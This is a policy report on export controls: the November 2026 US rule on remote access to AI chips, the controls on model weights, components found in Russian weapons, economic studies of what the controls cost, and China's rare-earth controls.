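The Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed the gap in stages. Its October 2022 rule covered chips going to China. From November 2023, exporters also needed a licence to send the chips to Chinese-headquartered companies elsewhere, and the bureau gave a Chinese cloud provider's foreign data centre as an example. Some sellers may have thought this requirement lapsed in May 2025, when the bureau stopped enforcing a later rule on AI chips. Quartz (2026) reported questions about whether Chinese companies had since obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. On 31 May 2026 the bureau confirmed in guidance that the 2023 requirement was still in force, as Greenberg Traurig's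 *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains.

A data centre with no Chinese owners could still buy the chips legally and rent them to a Chinese laboratory. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reported suspicions that Megaspeed International, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, had sold Chinese companies this kind of access.

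### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security released a new rule on remote access in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reported that the rule runs to 132 pages and that the bureau issued it without first asking for comments. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

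"Super Intelligence", or SI, is the rule's term for AI, which an executive order required agencies to use. The "advanced SI semiconductors" in the rule are ordinary AI chips, and the control applies whether or not anyone has built a superhuman system.

The rule does not declare renting to be an export. It puts the licence requirement on the chips and makes it depend on who will use them remotely. A company may need a licence in any of these situations:

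- It wants to export AI chips and knows that they will go to a data centre that will supply a significant volume of computing to companies from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
- It already has the chips in a foreign data centre and wants to start supplying such customers.
- It was supplying them before the rule came out and wants to continue.

A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Under American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking questions.

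The second situation can require a licence even if the chips never leave their rack, because American law treats a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country as a transfer, which is subject to licensing just as an export is. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that this applies even if the data centre had no part in the original export. It also applies to a covered American chip inside a foreign-made server, however small the chip's share of the server's value.

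The rule does not seem to cover a data centre in Virginia, because it applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and the chips there stay in the United States. A Chinese company could therefore rent computing power from an American site without a licence, unless some other restriction applied, even though renting the same computing power from a Malaysian site would require one.

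Officials will consider each application on its merits. In contrast, they presume they will refuse applications to ship Nvidia's B300 to China, so a Chinese laboratory might get permission to rent a chip that it could not buy.

#### What counts as a significant volume

The threshold is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. Dividing this by the TPP of a single chip gives the limit for two of Nvidia's models:

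12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 B300s

The figure seems to apply to all the relevant customers of a data centre combined. If ten Chinese companies each rented 100 H100s at one site, the total would be 15.8 million, and the operator would need a licence even though no single customer came near the limit.

Operators also have to count "linked data centres" together, meaning sites that share resources, balance their workloads and copy data between them as a single system. Otherwise, a company could split a large installation among several buildings and keep each below 12 million. Morrison Foerster expect the threshold and how sites are counted together to be key issues in the public comments, and suggest that operators consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest.

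The limit is harder to avoid when training a large model than when running one. Training requires constant communication among the chips, so a developer who rented 700 H100s at each of twenty unconnected sites would struggle to train one model on all of them. But a company that only wants to answer users' questions can put a copy of the model at each site and send each question to whichever copy is free.

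#### Checking who owns the customer

Data centres and chip exporters have to investigate their customers, including whether persons in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control them. Suppose a data centre in Johor rents 1,000 H100s to a start-up in Singapore. The start-up belongs to a Cayman Islands holding company, which belongs to a company in Shenzhen. The operator needs a licence because the start-up's ultimate parent is Chinese.

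If the Shenzhen company held only 30 per cent, the start-up might not have a Chinese parent. The operator would still have to find out about the stake and decide whether it gave the investor control. Even a start-up with no Chinese owners could resell its computing time to a laboratory in Beijing. The rule also covers indirect access, so the operator has to ask about its customers' customers.

#### The exemption for recommender systems

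The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos in a social media feed. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers them a smaller threat to national security than other AI systems.

The exemption lets large Chinese internet companies keep renting foreign computing for their ordinary business. It depends on how the chips are used, and the same H100s can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. The operator therefore has to know what its customer is running, although cloud companies usually promise customers not to inspect their workloads.

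#### Existing services

A data centre that was already supplying a significant volume to such customers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, or "face future export restrictions". Applying by that date is not enough. A separate 30-day provision covers some shipments that were already in transit.

The legal basis is weakest here. The bureau's published opinions allowed the data centre to rent out its chips when it imported them, and the data centre has not moved them or changed their use since. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements "contestable". The threatened penalty therefore concerns future purchases. That may be enough, because a data centre that cannot buy the next generation of chips will soon lose its other customers.

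#### Five more countries

The rule also requires a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the customer intends to do with them. The bureau sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

American companies are exempt from this part if the exporter files certain reports. An exporter would therefore need a licence to supply a Brazilian bank's data centre but not Microsoft's next door. If Microsoft's site supplied more than the threshold to Chinese customers, the exemption would not cover that, because the control on remote access applies separately.

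The rule also addresses companies that might respond by designing their own AI chips. Factories that make or package advanced logic chips must presume that a chip is a controlled data-centre product unless they can show otherwise. They have fewer ways to show this if the designer is in a country where AI chips need a licence.

### Model weights and the AI Diffusion Rule

An AI model's weights, the numbers set during training, fit in a file, and anyone with the file, suitable chips and a fairly short program can run the model. A file of 100 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 200 gigabytes. It fits on a portable drive, and an ordinary office connection of one gigabit a second can send it abroad in about 27 minutes.

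Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, while developers of closed-weight models keep them on their own servers and let customers send in questions. Much like a company that rents a chip, a customer of a closed-weight model uses it without ever receiving it.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced the first American export control on model weights. It created entry 4E091 for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The control applied worldwide, so a developer would have needed a licence or a licence exception to put a copy of its own model in a foreign data centre.

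Developers commonly estimate training operations with this formula:

Operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A token is a word or part of a word in the training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four to calculate how to correct the weight. Training a model with 500 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is under the threshold, and doubling the tokens to 40 trillion raises the total to 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is over it. This version of the formula assumes that the model uses all its weights for every token, which many recent models do not.

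The threshold of 10²⁶ also gives a sense of how strict the later limit on rented computing is. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed with 16-bit numbers completes about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 760 of them complete about 3 × 10¹⁷:

10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 330 million seconds, or about ten and a half years

Training a model of the size that 4E091 covered would take about 100 days on 29,000 H100s. The November 2026 rule thus applies to installations that are far too small to train such a model but large enough to adapt an existing model or run one for many users.

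The number of operations used to train a model is an awkward control parameter. A laboratory can measure a carbon fibre's stiffness without the manufacturer's help, but an official with a file of weights can only count them, and needs the developer's records to learn how many operations the developer used to train the model. The number is also an imperfect guide to ability. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same performance, and they can train a small model on the answers of a larger one. A fixed threshold would in time have exempted models as capable as those it was meant to control.

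The rest of the Diffusion Rule concerned chips and caused most of the opposition. It sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies had few restrictions, and countries under arms embargoes were mostly cut off. Each country in between had a quota of 790 million TPP, equivalent to about 50,000 high-end chips, and could double it by making certain commitments to the US government, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

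The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. Chip companies and allied governments protested. Days before the May deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The bureau formally rescinded it only in November 2026, through the remote-access rule. That rule also removed 4E091, the control on model weights, which had been in the regulations for 22 months but was never enforced.

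The American control list now has no specific entry for closed weights. A catch-all control could still require a developer to get a licence before sending them to a customer it knew was building missiles. Sanctions also apply to weights as they do to anything else.

### Could the Wassenaar list cover weights?

The Wassenaar list has no entry for weights either. Its two general notes do not add one, because they only set out how entries for technology and software apply. Whether weights are technology, software or neither still matters for existing entries that might cover specialised models and for any future entry.

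The list defines software as one or more programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out. Weights contain no instructions and are just numbers that a separate program reads, much as a spreadsheet program reads a table. However, that program is short and much the same for many models, and the weights account for nearly all the differences in how models behave. A regulator could reasonably treat the program and the weights as one piece of software, since neither does anything useful alone.

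American officials classify model weights as technology, as the E in 4E091 indicates. Technology can include a table of numbers, and weights are useful for developing other models because someone who has them can train them further. However, unlike a blueprint, which tells an engineer how to make something else, a file of weights is already the finished product, and an engineer cannot learn how to build a model by reading it.

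Suppose a company trains a model solely to turn abstract circuit descriptions into factory layouts for gate-all-around transistors. The list controls software specially designed for that job, so the company needs a licence to send the complete system abroad. If it sends only the weights, to a colleague there who already has the program that runs them, it needs a licence under that entry only if weights count as software or as part of it.

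General-purpose models fit the existing entries less closely. By definition, required technology must be "peculiarly responsible" for a controlled characteristic, such as a carbon fibre's stiffness. A chatbot's weights do not meet that test, although they may contain facts about furnace temperatures from its training text.

The participating states could avoid the argument by writing an entry that names weights, as the United States did. They would still have to class weights as software or technology, because the exemptions differ. The exemption for basic scientific research applies only to technology, so if weights were technology, a university might be able to share those from a purely scientific project. The retail exemption applies only to software. If weights were software, a company could sell its model file online without a licence to anyone who could install it without help, unless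 the states overrode the exemption as they did for encryption.

#### Are published weights in the public domain?

Both notes exempt anything in the public domain. Weights that a developer posts under a standard open-source licence fit this exemption well, because anyone may copy and share them.

Some developers publish weights on narrower terms, which may forbid certain uses or require very large companies to ask permission. Supporters of exempting these weights too could argue that the definition concerns only restrictions on sharing information, and a ban on using a model for fraud does not stop anyone from sharing the file. Opponents could reply that requiring recipients to pass on the same conditions with the file is itself a restriction on dissemination. Weights given only to approved researchers who promise not to share them clearly do not qualify for the exemption.

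The public-domain exemption is harder to apply to the first publication of model weights. Until the developer uploads the file, the weights are not in the public domain, so a strict official could call the upload an unlicensed export of controlled information. Governments have generally not read the exemption this way, because it would then protect everyone except the publisher. 4E091 avoided the question by leaving published weights uncontrolled.

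Because of the exemption, a developer could have needed a licence under 4E091 to send its weights to one foreign company, but none to publish them where any company or army could download them. Defenders of the exemption argue that a licence requirement is pointless for a file anyone can download, and that researchers need open models to study how they work and fail. Both points are true of weights that are already public, but they are weaker reasons to leave the first release of a much more capable model uncontrolled, because nobody can recall the file afterwards.

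### What regulators need to know

Like most entries on the Wassenaar list, 4E091 controlled a type of item. The remote-access rule mainly controls end use, so it requires different information.

| Control | What decides whether a licence is needed | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips (3A090) | Processing performance and density | The manufacturer; a laboratory can check |
| Closed weights (4E091, rescinded) | Operations used in training | The developer |
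| Rented computing | Customers' headquarters and parents, and the volume they use | The data centre, if its customers are truthful |
| Recommender exemption | What the customer's programs do | The customer |

Item-based controls are easier to apply because an exporter can classify a product once and then sell it many times. But a TPP threshold applies equally to a cancer hospital and a weapons laboratory until an official reviews the application, and manufacturers can design products that fall just below it.

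A control based on end use can exempt users such as hospitals, and chipmakers cannot avoid it by making a slightly slower chip. But after the sale, a customer may be taken over by a Chinese company, resell its capacity or switch from recommending videos to training a language model. The regulator therefore needs continuing reports from companies outside its territory, most of which would lose business if they examined their customers too closely. The January 2026 rule on sales to China has the same weakness.

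The remote-access rule combines the two methods by applying only to chips that meet the existing thresholds and measuring volume in TPP, which an operator can calculate from an inventory. Officials can check how many chips a site has by visiting it or examining its purchase records, and they can roughly confirm the number from electricity use. They have no comparable way to check who is behind a rental contract.

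### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle the legal difficulty by giving the bureau explicit power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do this, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The bill would let the bureau control a foreign customer's access to a listed item over a network, even if the chip itself is not exported or transferred. Its controls could then cover data centres on American soil, and the treatment of existing services would have a firmer legal basis. When the bureau issued its own rule in November 2026, it still relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

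Lawmakers also try to attach chip controls to the defence bill, because Congress passes one every year and a measure inside it does not need a separate vote. In 2025 the Senate's version included the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before exporting advanced chips to China and similar destinations. Negotiators dropped it from the final bill that December. A month later, the bureau adopted a related idea by making sufficient American supply a condition for selling H200s to China.

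On 3 December 2026, Congress was again considering adding stricter chip controls to the defence bill, and lawmakers were seeking President Trump's approval before moving ahead, according to The Washington Sun. A provision in that bill would be harder to reverse than the bureau's rules, because repealing it would require another act of Congress. The Trump administration stopped the AI Diffusion Rule with only an announcement.

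## Do these controls work, and what do they cost?

Whether export controls work depends on what a government wants from them. It may want to deny an item, so that a Russian missile plant, for example, never gets a certain milling machine. It may settle for delaying a capability, so that the plant gets the machine two years late, pays double for it or has to use a worse one. Or it may mainly want to track transfers, so that officials know who is buying such machines and can warn other governments.

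A control can fail at one of these aims and succeed at another. For example, a licence requirement that never stops a sale still leaves a record of every buyer. One forbidden part in a wrecked missile shows that denial was incomplete, but to measure delay, a researcher has to estimate what the buyer would have had without the control. Visibility is the hardest for outsiders to judge, because the Wassenaar states keep their reports to one another confidential.

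### Foreign parts in Russian weapons

Investigators in Ukraine take apart missiles and drones that Russia has fired and record the markings on the components. In August 2022, RUSI, a defence think tank in London, published an early count that found at least 450 foreign-made components in 27 weapons, according to Shephard Media's *Russian weapons riddled with Western electronic components, RUSI finds*. As many as 80 of these, about 18 per cent, were subject to export controls, so most were probably ordinary commercial parts.

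Later counts are larger. KSE Institute's *Challenges of export controls enforcement* (2024) covers almost 2,800 foreign components from destroyed or captured Russian equipment. By August 2026 Ukraine had counted 5,816 foreign parts in 202 weapon systems, according to TechRadar's *Russia is racing to build eleven thousand strike drones this month*. The KSE report also puts Russia's imports of components critical to its arms industry at more than $22 billion in the first ten months of 2023, well after the main sanctions began.

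The most detailed data come from Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation whose staff inspect weapons where they are used. The table gives the origins of 3,211 components from Russian weapons, as reported in Hayes's *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (2025).

| Weapons | Foreign | Russian | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic and cruise missiles | 52.5% | 36.2% | 11.2% |
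| Drones | 67.7% | 7.4% | 24.9% |

Investigators identified the brand of more than 1,400 components in 20 Iranian-designed Shahed-type drones, and all but 15 were foreign. The remains of one North Korean ballistic missile contained more than 290 components, all foreign.

A part's manufacturing date also matters, because a Russian company could have bought a chip legally in 2019. *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (Yurchenko, 2026) describes a Ukrainian intelligence report on a jet-powered drone that crashed near Kyiv in August 2026. The drone contained nearly 100 non-Russian components. Only 12 had a readable date, of which seven were from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024.

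A Kh-69 cruise missile from August 2024 provides evidence to the contrary. Russian companies had made 29 per cent of its components dated 2021, but 90 per cent of those dated 2023 and 94 per cent of those dated 2024. The manufacturer may have lost its supply of new foreign parts and switched to Russian ones. Another possible explanation is that it had plenty of old foreign parts in stock and bought only the rest new. The figures cover a single missile, so they aren't conclusive.

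Ukraine supplies much of this evidence and wants tighter sanctions, but the independent British data support the main point. A more serious limitation is that wreckage contains only the parts that got through, and nobody can count those that did not.

#### Were the parts on a control list?

Most of the parts were not on the export control regimes' lists. Hayes writes that preliminary analysis suggests very few components in the Shahed drones met the thresholds of the Missile Technology Control Regime. Conflict Armament Research sent manufacturers more than 1,500 requests to trace parts, and companies and governments often replied that the part had not needed a licence when it was sold. One European company said its signal relay was hard to control because it made the relay in huge numbers, without serial numbers, for many civilian industries and sold it through several distributors.

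The EU, Japan, Britain and the United States responded to the war by drawing up a Common High Priority List of goods that Russia's arms makers seek, with 50 customs codes in four tiers. The list is meant to help exporters and officials identify which goods, already subject to sanctions or other controls, need the closest checks. It is not itself a control list. More than 90 per cent of the components sampled from three weapon types fell under its codes. The top tier, which consists of integrated circuits, accounted for about 40 per cent of the components from Kh-69 missiles and over 25 per cent of those from the drones.

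A voltage regulator in a drone is poor evidence against the Wassenaar list, which never covered voltage regulators. The sanctions and catch-all controls that governments added specifically for Russia failed to keep it out. The wreckage is much weaker evidence about whether the list kept advanced items from Russia. If a missile contains no listed gyroscope, the control may have worked, or the designers may have managed with a cheaper, unlisted one.

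#### How the parts got there

Investigators found no evidence that the manufacturers had sold such parts directly to Russia since the invasion. Hundreds of the supply chains the investigators traced went through a few large distributors. From there, the goods usually passed through trading companies that had no link to the Russian state and only wanted to make money.

Sanctions changed the supply routes. A Russian maker of satellite navigation units stopped buying in Europe immediately after February 2022, and its purchases from China and Hong Kong rose. Investigators have no evidence that the authorities there knew of the cases the investigators traced. New intermediaries can replace sanctioned ones almost as fast as governments name them, according to *US tech found in Russian ballistic missiles* (Livingstone, 2026). Sellers' checks can also be weak. In 2025, journalists from the Kyiv Independent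 ordered American chips while posing as a Russian defence company, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Sustaining War Machine Despite Western Sanctions*.

Published estimates of each country's share of the components in Russian weapons can mislead. In 2024 Ukrainian investigators attributed about 70 per cent of the foreign components in Russian missiles to American companies. In December 2025 Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's commissioner for sanctions policy, said that China supplied most of the components in Russian drones and missiles, and RBC-Ukraine's *Chinese components make up 70% of Russian drones and missiles* (2025) also put China's share at 70 per cent. Both figures could be roughly right. An American company may design a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes, a Malaysian plant packages and a Hong Kong dealer sells, so each country's share depends on which of these companies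 the investigator counts. The second figure also includes drones, which use different parts from ballistic missiles.

Machine tools are closer to what the Wassenaar list was written for. In October 2026 Ukrainian intelligence listed 30 foreign-made items at Russian arms plants, 17 of them from outside China (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukrainian intelligence says Russia’s missile makers use gear from seven countries*). A machine tool can run for decades, so the plants may have bought some of these before the war. The Chinese machines contained European, Japanese and Taiwanese parts. Refusing a licence for a complete machine achieves less if a Chinese toolmaker can buy the important parts and build a similar one.

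#### What the controls achieved against Russia

The controls on ordinary electronics have largely failed to keep them from Russia. Whether they have delayed its arms production is harder to assess. Inkstick's *Can Russia Keep Up its Military Spending?* reports that a July 2025 KSE Institute study found Russia's arms industry still critically dependent on foreign suppliers, so restrictions could still raise its costs. But by mid-2026 Russia was making more than 100 ballistic and other high-speed missiles a month, according to military officials whom Livingstone cites. Production grew despite any delay, though Russia might have built more with free access to parts.

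Euromaidan Press' *Export controls need Cold War-style overhaul to stop weapons tech flow* summarises an analysis in *Foreign Policy* that found the present controls far less effective than those of the Cold War. That is a fair description of the results, but CoCom had an easier task. Its members made most of the world's advanced electronics, and fewer of those went into consumer goods, conditions that a return to CoCom's rules would not bring back.

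It has become easier to see where goods end up, but mostly after the fact. Investigators learned which distributors mattered by taking weapons apart, because the sale of an unlisted part to Hong Kong usually leaves no licensing record. Listed items can also be missed. The British list controls almost all aircraft parts, but only for export to Iran. Many British firms that don't trade with Iran record these parts as uncontrolled to save work, so a foreign customer who later resells one may never learn that a control exists.

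Hayes therefore proposes stronger end-use controls instead of longer lists. An exporter would need a licence for any item, listed or not, if it knew, had been told or had reason to suspect that the item might go to a prohibited use. Existing British end-use controls do not apply on suspicion alone. Vlasiuk has asked for broader measures: the same sanctions in every allied country, restrictions on about 110 materials used in missiles, and stricter licensing of electronics. Both plans would put pressure on distributors in participating countries but would not reach a Chinese factory that makes an equivalent part, a problem Hayes describes as significant and growing.

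### What controls did to trade and companies

Investigators can examine wreckage to learn what buyers obtained. Economists estimate sellers' losses by comparing companies or products that the controls affect with similar ones that they don't.

In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied American companies with Chinese customers that the US government had put on one of three lists. The best known is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply with certain goods. Officials usually refuse these licences. The researchers collected 732 Chinese names from the lists and matched them with a commercial database of suppliers and customers.

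They then compared each affected supplier with other American exporters to China in the same industry and size group, from three years before the listing to three years after. This comparison matters because the trade war of 2018 and 2019 hit all these exporters. The table gives the main results for affected suppliers.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Share price over 20 days, after allowing for market movements | Down 2.5% |
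| Revenue | Down 8.6% |
| Employees | Down 6.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by a quarter of its average |
| Capital investment | No significant change |

The fall in share prices cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, for a total of about $130 billion across 156 companies. That figure reflects what investors expected the companies to lose and does not measure lost sales.

The suppliers stopped selling to listed customers, as the government intended. Although the law did not require it, they also ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers, perhaps because they feared that those customers would resell the goods or be listed themselves. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not make up for the loss with new customers in the United States or allied countries.

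The listed Chinese companies did better at finding replacements. They signed up new Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Foreign companies that already sold to them, and that the American controls did not cover, saw their revenue rise. The government wanted to deny the listed companies goods, but it cut off only the American supply. However, the data show how many suppliers a company had, not how good they were, so a Chinese company that switched from an American toolmaker to another supplier may have ended up with worse tools.

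*Technological Decoupling Between the U.S. and China* (Deseatnicov, Fukao and colleagues, 2024) found no evidence that export controls reduced American exports of controlled products to China. It used monthly data on American exports to 231 countries from 2017 to 2021. Customs codes don't match control entries, so the study linked them in six ways, including manual matching, a German government table, and software that compares the meaning of descriptions. Relative to exports of other products and exports to other countries, exports of controlled products to China were not significantly different under five of these methods and were slightly higher under the sixth. China's retaliatory tariffs did reduce American exports.

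The result varied by industry. Controls went with lower exports of transport equipment but higher exports of machinery and precision instruments.

There are good reasons not to read this as proof that controls had no effect. The customs codes in the six versions covered 22 to 40 per cent of American exports to China, while in 2022 only 0.72 per cent of those exports went out under a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security. Even with the narrowest set of codes, licensed goods made up roughly 3 per cent of the trade:

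0.72 ÷ 22 ≈ 0.033

Licensed shipments were such a small share of the total that it would barely have changed even if the bureau had blocked them all. Few products joined or left the control list during those years, so the estimate mostly compares different products rather than the same product before and after a control. China also buys many chips and machines for reasons unrelated to the controls, which could hide a fall caused by them. The data end before the major changes to the controls in October 2022.

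The effects of export controls are easier to detect when the rules are narrow. In August 2020 the United States tightened its controls on foreign goods made with American technology, a change aimed at the phone maker Huawei. Japan's exports of phones and related equipment to China then fell markedly, according to a study by Hayakawa and others that Deseatnicov and colleagues cite. They also cite work by Afesorgbor on world trade from 1962 to 2014 that found no significant effect of export restrictions on trade volumes. A possible explanation is that controls usually hurt particular suppliers and customers badly but affect too little trade to show up in national totals.

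### Did the chip controls slow Chinese AI?

The evidence on AI is more indirect because nobody outside China can count the chips in its data centres. It comes from Chinese developers' disclosures, American officials' statements and the cases prosecutors bring to court.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that it had trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, chips that the first American rule did not cover. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) reports that Tencent used the H20, another chip below the thresholds, for its Hunyuan-Large model, and argues that more efficient software had eroded the advantage the controls were meant to protect. Both chips were legal to export when Nvidia designed them, so these examples tell us more about where officials set the thresholds than about smuggling.

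Some chips are smuggled despite the controls. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to show whether smuggling was a minor source of China's computing power or one of its main sources.

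Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. That was a small fraction of Nvidia's output, but enough for several large training clusters. The bureau has an interest in making the controls look effective. The estimate is also well over a year old, and Chinese factories have had time to expand.

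Even with perfect figures, researchers could not isolate the effect of the controls, because they cannot observe what would have happened in China without them. Chinese developers stockpiled chips before each deadline, rented others abroad and learned to use them more efficiently, while their government subsidised domestic chipmakers. The United States also kept changing its rules, tightening them for the H20 chip and then relaxing them for the faster H200.

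#### The case that controls slowed Chinese developers

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Chinese companies have also gone to considerable trouble to rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia and elsewhere, which they would have less reason to do if Huawei could supply enough good ones. Without EUV lithography, Chinese factories have to make advanced chips with older machines and more exposures, which raises costs and the number of defective chips.

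Chinese developers with fewer chips remain at a disadvantage even if they train models more efficiently. If DeepSeek finds a way to train a model with half the computing power, an American laboratory can adopt the method once DeepSeek publishes it and still have more chips to use it on. A good Chinese model is therefore weak evidence that chips don't matter, since its developer might have produced a better one, or the same one sooner, with more chips.

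#### The case that controls sped up substitution

Critics reply that the controls created a market for Chinese suppliers that had struggled to win customers from Nvidia. The Chinese companies in the study by Crosignani and colleagues replaced lost American suppliers mainly with domestic ones. The same study cites research by Han, Jiang and Mei that found American controls had encouraged Chinese innovation. A January 2025 Brookings article, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), argued that controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress because engineers had to learn to use limited computing power efficiently.

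*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that buyers who lose access to advanced chips at first turn to smuggling, weaker chips and rented computing. Over the years, they have a growing incentive to build a supply chain without American technology. That would be extremely difficult, but if it succeeded, the United States would have less leverage than before.

China had begun replacing foreign technology with its own before the controls. In 2015, seven years before the first American rule on AI chips, it announced a plan to become more self-sufficient in chips and other technology. The controls probably strengthened an effort that would have continued anyway, but nobody has measured by how much.

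The two cases are compatible if the controls set Chinese developers back a few years in computing but also bring forward the day when they no longer need Nvidia. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends largely on timing. A short delay is very valuable to a government that expects the next few years of AI to decide the military balance, but a government that expects a long competition has more reason to worry about the Chinese industry it is helping to create.

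The outcome also depends on controls on chipmaking tools, which limit how fast that industry can grow. Chen and Tozzi (2026) argue in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that the United States must persuade its partners to join. Earlier evidence supports this. Crosignani and colleagues describe how Chinese companies on the US lists bought more from ASML while only American toolmakers faced restrictions.

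### What controls cost the countries that impose them

Export controls can cost individual companies a large amount in lost sales. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a report that American restrictions would take $8 billion off Nvidia's sales in a single quarter. Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, uses an economic model to estimate that American companies could lose about $77 billion of semiconductor sales in the first year after a complete break with China. No government has stopped all chip sales to China, so this figure is not an estimate of what existing controls have cost.

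The model is more useful for estimating who would gain. Companies in South Korea would pick up about $21 billion of the lost sales, compared with $15 billion for the EU, $14 billion for Taiwan, $12 billion for Japan and only $9 billion for mainland China. If that is roughly right, most of the sales lost when the United States acts alone go to companies in allied countries, which is one reason it presses its allies to adopt the same controls.

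**Research and development.** Chipmakers say they need Chinese revenue to pay for the next generation of products. The argument is plausible, because designing a chip costs the same however many the company sells. But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a 2024 analysis of thirty companies by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which found no negative effect on innovation. In the study of company accounts, the affected suppliers cut jobs but did not significantly cut capital investment. Thirty companies are a small sample, though, and harm could still appear, because a project cancelled in 2023 might not have produced a chip until 2027.

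Economists have also asked whether the economic benefits of controls could outweigh their costs. *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade* models two countries that license technology to each other while their relations worsen. In the model, the United States has no reason to impose controls if it cares only about its citizens' consumption. The case for controls therefore has to rest on the value of security, which economists can't measure from trade data.

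A licence that arrives after the customer has bought elsewhere loses the exporter the sale, just as a refusal would. Companies often complain about delays but seldom give figures. In October 2026 QuIC, an association of European quantum companies, asked for faster licensing under the EU's new quantum controls and for South Korea to be added to EU001, the EU's general licence for exports to a few close partners. Ivezic (2026) points out in *Quantum Export Controls* that QuIC's paper contained no data on how long licences take.

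The association may well be right. A young company with one foreign order can't easily wait six months for permission. But without data on processing times, officials can't tell whether the problem is slow licensing in one country, incomplete applications or a few well-known difficult cases. The request on South Korea depends less on such data than on whether the EU trusts Korean controls.

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If classifying products and checking customers costs a company €20,000 a year, that is 0.1 per cent of export sales for a manufacturer that exports €20 million of goods, and 10 per cent for one that exports €200,000. Deseatnicov and colleagues expect some firms to stop exporting when the cost is too high.

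Hayes notes that a thorough check is unattractive to a company that sells small quantities of low-value components to many customers. A distributor that makes €30 on a bag of voltage regulators has little reason to spend an afternoon investigating the buyer. British enforcement officials have tried to give sellers more reason to check by asking exporters to prove that they did, under threat of prosecution for breaking the Russia sanctions. Hayes objects that most of these exporters are trying to comply, and that the law already gives a defence to those who had no reasonable grounds for suspicion.

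Export controls take up university staff time and lead researchers to avoid some projects. A laboratory may leave a foreign student off a project on controlled technology because applying for a licence is too much trouble, and trade figures don't capture such decisions. The dispute over hacking tools is the clearest documented case, because the researchers could name the work that the controls threatened. The controls also burden most other fields, but that burden has not been measured.

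### China's own controls

Export controls can also provoke retaliation, and China now has the legal means for it. In August 2020 it revised its catalogue of restricted technology exports for the first time in twelve years. That October it passed an Export Control Law to control exports on national security grounds. Regulations on dual-use items and a single list of about 700 of them followed in December 2024. The list's categories and product groups closely resemble those of the Wassenaar list.

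Some of China's controls serve the same purpose as Western ones, while others use its position as the main supplier of certain materials. The best example of the second kind is the controls on rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and other products. Adding a little of the rare earths dysprosium or terbium helps a magnet stay strong when hot, so carmakers use them in electric motors and arms makers use them in the motors that steer missiles.

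In April 2025 China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths, and magnets containing them, to any country. Within weeks, Ford and Suzuki had to stop some production. In October China announced much wider rules, which would have covered some foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. These resemble the American rules that cover foreign machines with American parts. After talks with the United States, China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026 but kept the April licence requirement.

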